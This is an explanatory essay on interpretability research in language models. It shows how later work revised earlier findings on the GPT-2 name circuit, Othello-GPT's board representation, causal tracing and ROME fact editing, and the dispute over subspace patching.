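The evidence is stronger for some of these roles than for others. To test whether name movers copy names, the authors simulated a name mover attending to a name and checked whether that name was among the five words the head most promoted. This happened in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. But they did not know what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend, and they omitted some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

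They also used the explanation to design inputs that would cause errors. If GPT-2 rules out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model favored the wrong name from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

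### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging whether they had found the right set of heads. All three use F, the average logit difference. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and C \ K is the circuit without a set of heads K.

The first criterion is **faithfulness**, which requires the circuit to perform about as well as the whole model when researchers switch off the other heads:

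|F(M) − F(C)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46

The circuit kept 87 percent of the original logit difference. To switch off a head, the authors replaced its output with its average over sentences with three different names. They had found a mistake in their own early version, which used averages over the original kind of sentence, where a name always appears twice. Those averages still carried the information that some name was repeated, so switching off the heads that detect repetition seemed to have little effect.

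Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they switched off all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because the backup heads took over. A circuit without the backup heads could therefore pass the faithfulness test and still leave out part of the mechanism.

**Completeness** addresses this by requiring the circuit and the model to perform alike after any set of heads K is removed from both, so |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible subsets, so the researchers tested a sample. The circuit did well when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads at once. When they searched for the worst case, they found sets with a gap as large as 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original score. A simpler baseline circuit did about equally badly on this search.

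**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads in the circuit where removing the head along with the set gave a different result from removing the set alone. Every head passed, but the smallest effect was about 1 percent of the original logit difference.

So the preprint openly reported that the circuit had failed its hardest test.

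### What the ICLR reviewers objected to

Chan recalled being impressed by one critical reviewer, who wrote a review and a response to the authors' rebuttal. Chan thought the reviewer's two main objections were correct.

One objection was that the task definition didn't match the measurement. The preprint described such sentences as ones that "should be completed with 'Mary'", which suggests that the circuit explains why the model outputs "Mary", but the experiments measured whether "Mary" scored higher than "John". If the model gave "Mary" a probability of 2 percent, "John" 0.1 percent and "the" 60 percent, it would almost certainly not output "Mary", but the logit difference between the two names would be about 3.0, close to the average in the paper. The preprint did report that the correct name had an average probability of only 49 percent.

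The choice of definition affects how good the model seems at the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model and task, reports 79.7 percent accuracy rather than 99.3 percent. That study treated "Mary" as the expected next word, which probably explains most of the gap. According to Chan, the earlier paper's authors clarified their definition only near the end of the review, thanks to the reviewer.

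The other objection concerned the use of averages. The faithfulness test compares the model's average logit difference with the circuit's, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Two invented sentences are enough to show the problem:

| | Whole model | Circuit | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Sentence 2 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

The averages match exactly, so the circuit would score 100 percent for faithfulness. But it is off by 5 on each sentence, and on the second it ranks the wrong name higher. The mean absolute difference would reveal the mismatch because it averages the gaps while ignoring their sign.

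Chan nevertheless defended the mean logit difference as the right measure for this paper. Researchers who want to explain why a model performs well may not care about random variation between sentences, which they would also have to explain under a stricter measure. Chan granted that this argument fails if they want to understand the model's mistakes. The defense is reasonable for a claim about average behavior, but readers told that a circuit "performs the task" would probably expect it to agree with the model on individual sentences.

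The program chairs, who run the conference's review process, also intervened. They asked the authors for "a stronger and more critical limitation discussion", and told them to justify their claims or stop overstating them. The November 2022 preprint had covered its general limitations in a single paragraph, which mentioned a few components the authors did not understand and the small size of GPT-2. Chan said the review had led the authors to significantly tone down several strong claims, and that the experience was one reason for thinking better of academic peer review. Chan had worked on the authors' side and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits of the review, so this is fairly good evidence that it helped.

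The number of heads in the circuit also differs between versions of *Interpretability in the Wild*. The abstract for a NeurIPS 2022 workshop counts 28, while the preprint counts 26. Reviewers probably did not prompt the change, because the preprint already had the lower number in early November 2022 and the abstract in ICLR's listing of the accepted paper still has 28. The authors may have changed a cutoff. They admitted that their selection of the eight backup heads, based on a minimum effect of 2 percent, was arbitrary, but said that the exact choice made little difference to how the circuit behaved.

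### Later tests of the GPT-2 circuit

After the preprint came out, Alexandre Variengien, one of its authors, retested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that Redwood had developed. Researchers state which paths through the model matter, then replace the activations on all other paths with ones from a sentence with different names. If they identified the right paths, the model should behave as before.

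Variengien first let the model's other main components, its MLP layers, run normally, since the paper had not studied them. The average logit difference was 1.85, or about 50 percent of the original, compared with 87 percent in the faithfulness test. A second experiment also restricted the paths through those layers, and the average fell to 0.83, or 22 percent. The standard deviation was 2.13 in both experiments, larger than either average, so the scrubbed model probably preferred the wrong name on many sentences.

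The drop is partly due to the harsher method. Activations from a random sentence disrupt a model more than averages do, and causal scrubbing tests individual connections, whereas the original test kept or removed whole heads. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had suggested, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims.

Chan agreed that the circuit was probably incomplete, but said the authors could not have known this when they ran their experiments, because their results inspired causal scrubbing. Chan also thought the circuit was overfitted to its metric, because it holds up poorly when the mean absolute difference replaces the mean logit difference. The reviewer had identified the weakness, but it remained in the circuit after review.

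Chan also argued that percentages of recovered performance can overstate how good an explanation is, a criticism that applies to much of the field. For example, if random guessing has a loss of 10, the full model 2.1, and the proposed explanation 2.6, then the explanation recovers 7.4 of the 7.9 points, or 93.7 percent. But a loss of 2.6 might be typical of a model a hundred times smaller, so the missing 6 percent could contain most of what makes the larger model worth studying.

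Other evidence is more favorable to the circuit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced it in GPT-2 medium, a larger model where Wang and colleagues had seen more complicated behavior in a preliminary look. It also found that about 78 percent of the heads in the circuit for another task, about the colors of objects, belonged to the name circuit. Interventions based on this overlap raised the model's accuracy on the color task from 49.6 to 93.7 percent. If the original circuit were only an artifact of one metric and 15 templates, it would probably not have helped with a different task in a different model. The sentences about Mary and John became a standard test case for new interpretability methods and later featured in a dispute over activation patching.

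## Othello-GPT and fact editing: two conference findings revised by later work

Later tests suggested that the GPT-2 circuit was incomplete. Later work also changed the interpretation of two other well-known findings from the same period, although their main experiments held up. These findings concerned how a network represents the board game Othello (ICLR 2023) and where a language model stores facts (NeurIPS 2022).

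### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to that player's color, so one move can change several distant squares.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, such as "F4". They did not give it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To check that it had not memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02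 percent.

They then asked whether the network kept track of the board. For each square, they trained probes to read from the activations whether it was black, white or empty. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations. Their nonlinear probe was a small two-layer network, which can also combine activations in more complicated ways. These were the lowest error rates in any layer:

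| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained network, so the probe itself was probably not computing the board from the list of moves.

The group also tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted its activations step by step until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, versus 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average was 0.06 errors.

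This was strong evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. But Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". Many interpretability methods assume that networks represent features as directions in activation space, which a linear probe can find. If a network this simple represented features nonlinearly, those methods might miss much of what larger networks compute.

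### Why "mine" and "yours" worked better than black and white

In a 2023 forum post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda showed that linear probes work well when discs are labeled as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. Nanda had noticed neurons that seemed to respond on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colors on even moves. This suggested that the network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move.

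For example, suppose the network stores a number v for the square F5, which is +1 if the disc there belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. It also stores a number t, which is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A linear probe for "black" computes a score av + bt + c, and training adjusts a, b and c to make the score positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

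| Disc on F5 | Turn | v | t | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | a + b + c |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | −a − b + c |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −a + b + c |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | a − b + c |

The two scores for a disc add up to 2c whether the disc is black or white, so c would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones, which no choice of weights allows. A nonlinear probe can avoid this problem by multiplying v by t, which gives +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. Nanda guessed that the original nonlinear probe had learned something equivalent. A linear probe for "mine" avoids the problem because it only needs to read v.

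Nanda got the main results in about 20 hours. In the post, he warned of likely errors in the finer details and called his intervention experiments the weakest part because they covered only a few examples. He also thanked Li, who had released the network, data and code, and two of Li's co-authors, Martin Wattenberg and David Bau, for their comments.

Nanda also reported hearing about an earlier discussion between Wattenberg and Chris Olah. Olah had correctly predicted that the representation was linear and the nonlinear probe was doing additional computation on it, while Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

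### From the post to a workshop paper

Wattenberg then joined Nanda and Lee in testing the claim more systematically on the original network, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). Andrew Lee ran all the paper's experiments and led the writing. The best linear probe for black, white and empty was 75.0 percent accurate, probably because it could recognize empty squares but could not distinguish the colors. The best linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 percent, slightly above the nonlinear color probe's 98.7 percent.

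The paper also addressed the gap Nanda had admitted in the post. To flip a disc, the researchers added one fixed vector to the activations in each layer, rather than adjusting them repeatedly with a nonlinear probe. Across 1,000 test cases, this averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the original method. They could also erase a disc this way, with an average of 0.02 errors.

Nanda and colleagues wrote that their results "do not contradict" the original paper. That is true of its main finding, which they strengthened by showing that a much simpler intervention also works. But their results do contradict its claim that the representation was essentially nonlinear, because the apparent nonlinearity came from the original researchers' choice of labels.

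Wattenberg offered an analogy that partly defends the original wording. Suppose a network calculates gravity, and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between two objects. That neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, so whether a representation counts as linear depends on which quantity the researcher has in mind. Still, one reason to prefer describing the Othello network in terms of "mine" and "yours" is that the rules are the same for both players, so a network that predicts moves for both can use those categories the same way on every turn.

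Another 2023 study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained its own Othello networks and also found a linear representation with the new labels, even in a one-layer network. The finding therefore isn't specific to the network that Li's group released.

The new account does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable, and that this became more common toward the end. They suggested that simpler rules might be enough when few squares are empty. However, changing the represented board still changed the network's moves in late positions.

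The correction was fairly quick. The original preprint appeared in October 2022, Nanda's post in 2023, and the follow-up preprint by September of that year. Nanda and colleagues published the follow-up that December at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analyzing neural networks for language. ICLR had selected the original paper for an oral presentation, and the abstract in the conference's listing still describes the representation as nonlinear. If any reviewer questioned this, the abstract did not change as a result. A reviewer who shared Olah's suspicion could have asked for an easy test, training the linear probe only on positions where it was Black's turn. Nanda found that such a probe was almost perfectly accurate.

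### How causal tracing and ROME work

When a language model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", some part of it must supply the city. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find that part. It is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times:

1. The model reads the normal sentence, and the researchers save its activations.
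2. The model reads the sentence again, but the researchers add random noise to its representation of "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. The researchers repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carries information about the answer.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect seemed to come from the MLP layers, which process each word's position separately. Restoring their output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention layers at the same word. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model store facts about a subject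 and retrieve them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

They tested this by editing the model with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats a weight matrix W in one MLP layer as a memory that converts a key vector k, representing a subject, into a value vector v, representing what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes a key k* for "Space Needle" and searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

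Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where the matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which equals v*, so the model now retrieves the new value. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, the added term is zero for any key at right angles to k*. An unrelated subject with such a key would keep its old value.

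On a test set of 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one 100 percent of the time on the original prompt and 96.4 percent of the time on paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before the edits.

Meng and colleagues then used this success as evidence of where the model stores facts. They applied ROME at different layers and words, and edits generalized best at the last word of the subject in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had shown the largest effects. They concluded that they understood "not only *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*". This comparison averaged over many facts, so it couldn't show whether each fact was easiest to edit in the layers where tracing had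 located it.

### Does tracing predict where editing works?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared causal tracing results with editing success for individual facts. Suppose causal tracing places the Space Needle's location around layer 6 and the Eiffel Tower's around layer 18. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, an edit at layer 6 should work better for the Space Needle than for the Eiffel Tower.

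They chose 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact, they edited one layer at a time, at nine layers from the first to the last, and calculated two scores at each. The tracing score is the share of the lost probability that returns when they restore the activations around that layer. In one example, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoration brought it back to 0.462, the tracing score would be 0.5. The rewrite score measures how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability an edit achieves:

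(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raised the false answer from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing and rewrite scores was −0.13, meaning edits there were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing score raised this to only 94.8 percent.

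ROME's average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. With so little variation between facts, even a real relationship might produce a weak correlation. The large effect of layer choice may also come mostly from the last layer, where editing worked less well. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, including paraphrases and effects on neighboring facts, and with other editing methods, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL, so ROME's high success rate probably doesn't explain their finding.

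"Does Localization Inform Editing?" also tested editing tasks designed to be more like causal tracing: erasing facts, strengthening them, and training the model to give the right answer even when its representation of the subject was noisy. The last task, which most resembles tracing, showed the clearest relationship between tracing scores and editing success, but the tracing score still explained only about 3 percent of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

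These results refute the assumption that causal tracing identifies the layer to edit for a particular fact, and they undermine the argument that a successful edit confirms the fact's location. They do not refute causal tracing as a measure of where a model carries information during a run, or show that ROME fails. Hase and colleagues still credited tracing with revealing the role of MLP layers at the last word of the subject, where ROME works better on average.

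Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, which fits part of the new result. But Hase and colleagues found that edits also worked far outside the middle layers. They suggested that because each layer adds to a running total, a strong edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They did not test this explanation, and they cautioned that their results covered simple English facts in two models and might not extend to larger models.

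Hase and colleagues posted their preprint in January 2023, eleven months after the preprint by Meng and colleagues and soon after the conference where the original paper appeared. As with the Othello correction, they had contact with the original researchers, and they thanked Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions. Their correction reached a more prominent venue than the Othello one. NeurIPS accepted the original paper as a poster in 2022 and the correction as a spotlight in 2023. Meng and colleagues already had both the tracing method and the editor, so reviewers of the original paper could have asked for a comparison fact by fact. Whether or not any reviewer did, the published argument still relied on comparing averages.

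### Is a successful edit evidence of location?

Researchers continued to combine tracing with editing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a non-transformer language model, and measured editing success layer by layer. This tests directly where editing works, without assuming that tracing has found the best layer. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) used activation patching and found that factual recall was localized while reasoning by association was spread out. It cited Hase and colleagues' result but still suggested that its findings could help researchers target edits. Hase and colleagues' evidence implies that whether they help would need a separate test.

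*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examined the wider practice of using edits to confirm a location. It studied a method that Li, Wattenberg and others had developed to make language models more truthful. The method uses probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and adds a vector to the output of each. Wang and Veitch first compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads in Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Editing the selected heads worked much better, which seemed to confirm that they were special.

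But the method computed its vectors from the same activations it used to select the heads, so its vectors for the other heads might have been poor. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads this way made the model about as truthful and informative as fine-tuning across all its heads did, but editing random heads often worked just as well. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each matched the full fine-tuning, though none of the five had scored highly on the probes.

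If editing any one of five heads can produce the whole effect, a successful edit to one of them cannot show that truthfulness is located there. Wang and Veitch concluded that such edits provide "little to no evidence" of location. Their experiment covers one behavior in one model, so it shows that inferring location from a successful edit can fail badly, but not how often it does. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may hold different information from the others.

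An earlier version appeared at an ICML 2024 workshop, and the 2025 version was for ICLR's blog post track. The wider problem with using edits as evidence thus took about three years to work through, although Hase and colleagues had raised it within a year. The problem is less damaging to the Othello finding, because Li and colleagues did not claim that the board was stored in only one place. Their edits also had to produce the right set of legal moves for each altered board, which is a more detailed prediction than a general increase in truthfulness.

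## The dispute over patching subspaces

Hase and colleagues showed that an edit can change a fact in layers where causal tracing finds little sign of it, but they did not test why. Later in 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed a mechanism. They argued that an intervention on one direction in a network's activations can change its behavior by switching on a normally dormant pathway. A researcher who saw only the changed behavior would wrongly conclude that the network normally uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion".

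Their main example used a method that Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others had introduced earlier that year. Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered in January 2024 with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accepting most of the measurements but rejecting the word "illusion". Geiger also co-wrote the version of the critique that ICLR published.

### Why patch a direction instead of a whole component?

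Ordinary activation patching replaces everything a component computes, which is too coarse if the component holds several pieces of information. For example, in the GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John, the signal that steers the model away from the repeated name mostly encodes that name's position (first or second) but also encodes some information about the name itself, so patching a whole head changes both. Patching single neurons may not separate them either, because a feature's direction in activation space can involve many neurons.

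To patch a direction, researchers choose a vector v of length one. If a is the activation in the run they want to change and b is the activation from another run, the patched activation is

a + (v · b − v · a)v

The patched activation matches b along v and a in every direction perpendicular to v. Researchers can also patch several directions together, which is why the technique is called subspace patching.

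Finding v is hard because there are infinitely many directions to choose from. **Distributed alignment search** (DAS), which Geiger and Wu helped develop, learns v by gradient descent, the same gradual adjustment that developers use to train networks. Researchers begin with a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. For the sentence about Mary and John, they might hypothesize that the model first computes whether the repeated name came first or second, then uses this position to pick the other name. They take a second sentence with the names in the opposite order, patch from it along v, and adjust v until the model behaves as if the order had changed. If the hypothesis is right and v encodes the position, the patched model should answer "John".

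They then test v on new sentences and report the interchange accuracy, the share of patches that produce the predicted answer. Wu and colleagues describe an early success on a small network that solved a logical task about equality. DAS showed that the network carried out a simple symbolic procedure exactly, but its variables were spread over many neurons, so ordinary patching could not find them.

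DAS evaluates a direction only by the model's output after the patch. Researchers can therefore use it without knowing the model's circuit, but it doesn't show how the patch produced its effect.

### How a patch can switch on a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues illustrated the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

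They call the first unit disconnected because it receives the input but has no effect on the output. They call the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third unit, h₃, carries the input to the output.

Suppose the network receives 1, and a researcher patches in values from a run where it received 5. Patching h₃ changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. If the researcher instead patches along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the two runs have the values 1/√2 and 5/√2 along it. The patch therefore adds 4/√2 times this vector, or (2, 2, 0). The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

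This patch works exactly as well as the one on h₃, although it doesn't change h₃. It takes the difference between the runs from h₁ and affects the output through h₂. Patching either unit alone would not change the output, because the output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is zero in both runs.

Makelov and colleagues expected to find the same arrangement in the MLP layers of language models. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden activations, which a weight matrix maps to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the output. These dimensions make up the matrix's **null space**, and the directions at right angles to it make up its **row space**.

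When an earlier component sends a signal to a later one, the MLP layers between them receive it too, whether or not they use it. Part of the signal will probably show up in their null spaces, like x in h₁. Their weight matrices can also write to almost any direction in the output, including the one the later component reads, so they have an equivalent of h₂. DAS could then find a successful direction in an MLP layer just because the layer is between the sender and the receiver.

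### The evidence from GPT-2

The sentences about Mary and John were a good test because Wang and colleagues had already mapped the circuit. Heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) send the position signal, and the name movers in later layers read it. The layer 8 MLP lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found it contributed little.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP layer and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. Besides interchange accuracy, they measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name:

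1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

A value of 0 percent means no change, and above 100 percent the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
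| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but patching one direction inside it nearly halved the model's preference for that name. Removing the null-space part of the direction eliminated most of that effect, even though this part cannot affect the output by itself. The result matches the toy network, where the patch depends on both the disconnected unit, which differs between inputs, and the dormant unit, which can change the output.

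They also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is probably their best evidence, because a random layer has learned nothing about names. The problem also occurred when they patched 100 dimensions at once instead of a single direction.

The evidence for the direction in the residual stream was much stronger. Removing the part that the name movers ignore made little difference, and the direction closely resembled one that the researchers had separately calculated from the name movers' attention. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 1 for identical directions and about 0.03 for random ones. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommended using DAS in the residual stream, where no earlier component can send a signal around the patch, and checking any result by other means.

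### The link to fact editing

For their second test, Makelov and colleagues took pairs of facts that the larger GPT-2 XL already recalled correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching along it would make the model give the second fact's answer for the first, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Many of these patches succeeded, but the effect disappeared when the null-space part of the direction was removed, and patching the whole MLP layer had almost no effect.

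They then compared such patches with ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts. ROME changes an MLP layer's weights, while a patch changes its activations, but the two can have nearly the same effect on the layer's output. In layers 20 to 35, the researchers could closely imitate ROME's edits with a slightly more general intervention on a single direction. When they removed the intervention's null-space part, the rewrite score fell below 0.001, meaning the intervention barely raised the probability of the false answer.

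This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in so many layers. An edit can build a new route from the subject to the false answer in almost any MLP layer between the two, whether or not the original fact is stored there. Makelov and colleagues objected only to treating a successful edit as evidence of where the fact was stored. They did not fault ROME as an editing tool, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

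### Does the null-space test reject good directions?

Wu and colleagues replied that the null-space test would also reject a direction that everyone considers sound. They used the critics' own three-unit network, where h₃ carries the signal and the sound direction is therefore (0, 0, 1). It splits into two parts:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The vector (0, −0.4, 0.8) is in the null space, because its effect on the output is 2(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing it leaves r = (0, 0.4, 0.2).

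With inputs of 1 and 5, the hidden units differ by (4, 0, 4). The dot product of this difference with r is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the patch adds 0.8r, or (0, 0.32, 0.16). This raises the output by 2(0.32) + 0.16 = 0.8, from 1 to 1.8. The full patch raised it to 5, so removing the null-space part eliminates 80 percent of the effect, which makes the sound direction look like an illusion by the critics' test.

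However, this result depends on the length of r. The patching formula assumes a vector of length one, but r has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling r to length one restores the entire effect. The rescaled vector is about (0, 0.89, 0.45), the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output rises by 4 to reach 5. Wu and colleagues noted that the critics' code rescales such vectors, but wrote, incorrectly, that this would make the sound direction look even worse.

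The same calculation for the direction between h₁ and h₂, which the critics call illusory, gives a surprising comparison:

| Direction | Full patch | Null-space part removed, not rescaled | Null-space part removed, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (h₃) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| "Illusory" (between h₁ and h₂) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions pass the test with rescaling, but without it both lose most of their effect, and the sound one loses more. So the 80 percent figure does not apply to the test as the critics ran it, but Wu and colleagues were right that the test can't identify the sound direction in this network.

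The failure may not occur in GPT-2. The toy network has one output, so its row space has one dimension, and the value along that dimension always contains the answer. Any direction that affects the output will therefore pass once rescaled. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 outputs, so what remains of a direction after removing its null-space part may contain little information about the names' positions. Makelov and colleagues found that the null-space part distinguished the two name orders much better than the remaining part did.

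Wu and colleagues also argued more generally that the activations real inputs produce will usually vary in some null-space directions, because nothing in training prevents this. An accurate description of how a network represents something may therefore include a null-space part. This argument is convincing, and it means that a null-space part is not enough to show that a direction is spurious. But the critics had also shown that patching the whole layer did not make the wrong name more likely, and that a random layer would work as well.

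### How much must a patch change?

The second main objection was that DAS had barely worked in the MLP layer, where the critics' patches flipped 0 to 4.2 percent of the answers. Wu and colleagues had earlier used DAS to study how Alpaca, another language model, solved a simple reasoning task, and interchange accuracy there was around 85 percent. They interpreted 4 percent as a failure to find any relevant structure. On this view, the low score was the correct result because the layer had no such structure, and a careful user would not have been misled.

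Makelov and colleagues had argued for using logit differences in the preprint. Several components often contribute to the same signal, so one component could consistently remove half of the model's preference without ever flipping an answer, even though three such components together would flip it.

Wu and colleagues countered that a large percentage drop in logit difference can reflect a trivial change in behavior. If a model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50 percent, but the model behaves as before. That is true, but GPT-2's probabilities for the two names were rarely so close. Reducing its average logit difference by 46.7 percent would make the correct name about 6.5 times as probable as the other name, down from 33 times, which is a considerable change even though the answer stays the same.

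The comparison with Alpaca is also loose, since the model and the task were both different. The direction in GPT-2's own residual stream is a better standard, and 4.2 percent still looks very weak next to its 74.8 percent. A researcher who measured interchange accuracy would have had reason to doubt this particular direction.

But the reply's experiments show why interchange accuracy can be too strict. Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each attention head in layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0 percent, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the position signal. Those two heads together scored less than 20 percent. Wu and colleagues plausibly concluded that the information was spread across many heads, but a researcher who took a low score to mean that a component was irrelevant would have discarded two heads that matter.

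Wu and colleagues had a stronger case against the experiment on facts. The critics had trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way might only produce the second fact's answer, and it would probably fail on any other pair. Wu and colleagues said they would not endorse this design, and that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples. The objection does not apply to the experiment on names, which used new sentences for testing. It is also weaker against the comparison with ROME, which also computes a separate edit for each fact.

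### Is it an illusion?

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names and got an interchange accuracy of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP layer, close to the original numbers. Both groups concluded that the MLP layer contributes almost nothing to tracking the names' positions, and both think DAS can find real structure. Wu and colleagues also agreed that the geometry the critics described will be common, but thought the evidence that it affects real language models was weak.

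Much of the remaining dispute is about how to describe the same mathematics. In the three-unit network, let s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂. Since 2h₂ = s − d, the output can be written as

s − d + h₃ = x − x + x

Patching s from 1 to 5 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, the same result as before. Described this way, the network has extra copies of x that normally cancel out, and no dormant unit. The patch changes one of those copies. Wu and colleagues see this as a fact about the network that a good method should be able to discover.

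Makelov and colleagues had considered this view in their preprint and conceded that, in the toy network, their distinction between sound and illusory directions was artificial. They thought cancellation was an unlikely explanation for GPT-2 because it would require strong features to cancel almost exactly, probably in every MLP layer between two communicating components, and would not explain why a layer with random weights also works. They also admitted that their argument assumes MLP layers and attention heads are natural units of explanation. They wrote that calling the direction illusory becomes "much more tenuous" if researchers may freely mix activations from different components.

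Whether "illusion" is a fair word depends on what a researcher claims. The patch proves that changing a direction changes the answer, so there is no illusion if the researcher claims only that. But the evidence from GPT-2 counts strongly against the claim that the model normally uses this direction to keep track of names. Papers about circuits usually make claims about how the model normally works, so the critics' warning is useful whatever one calls the effect.

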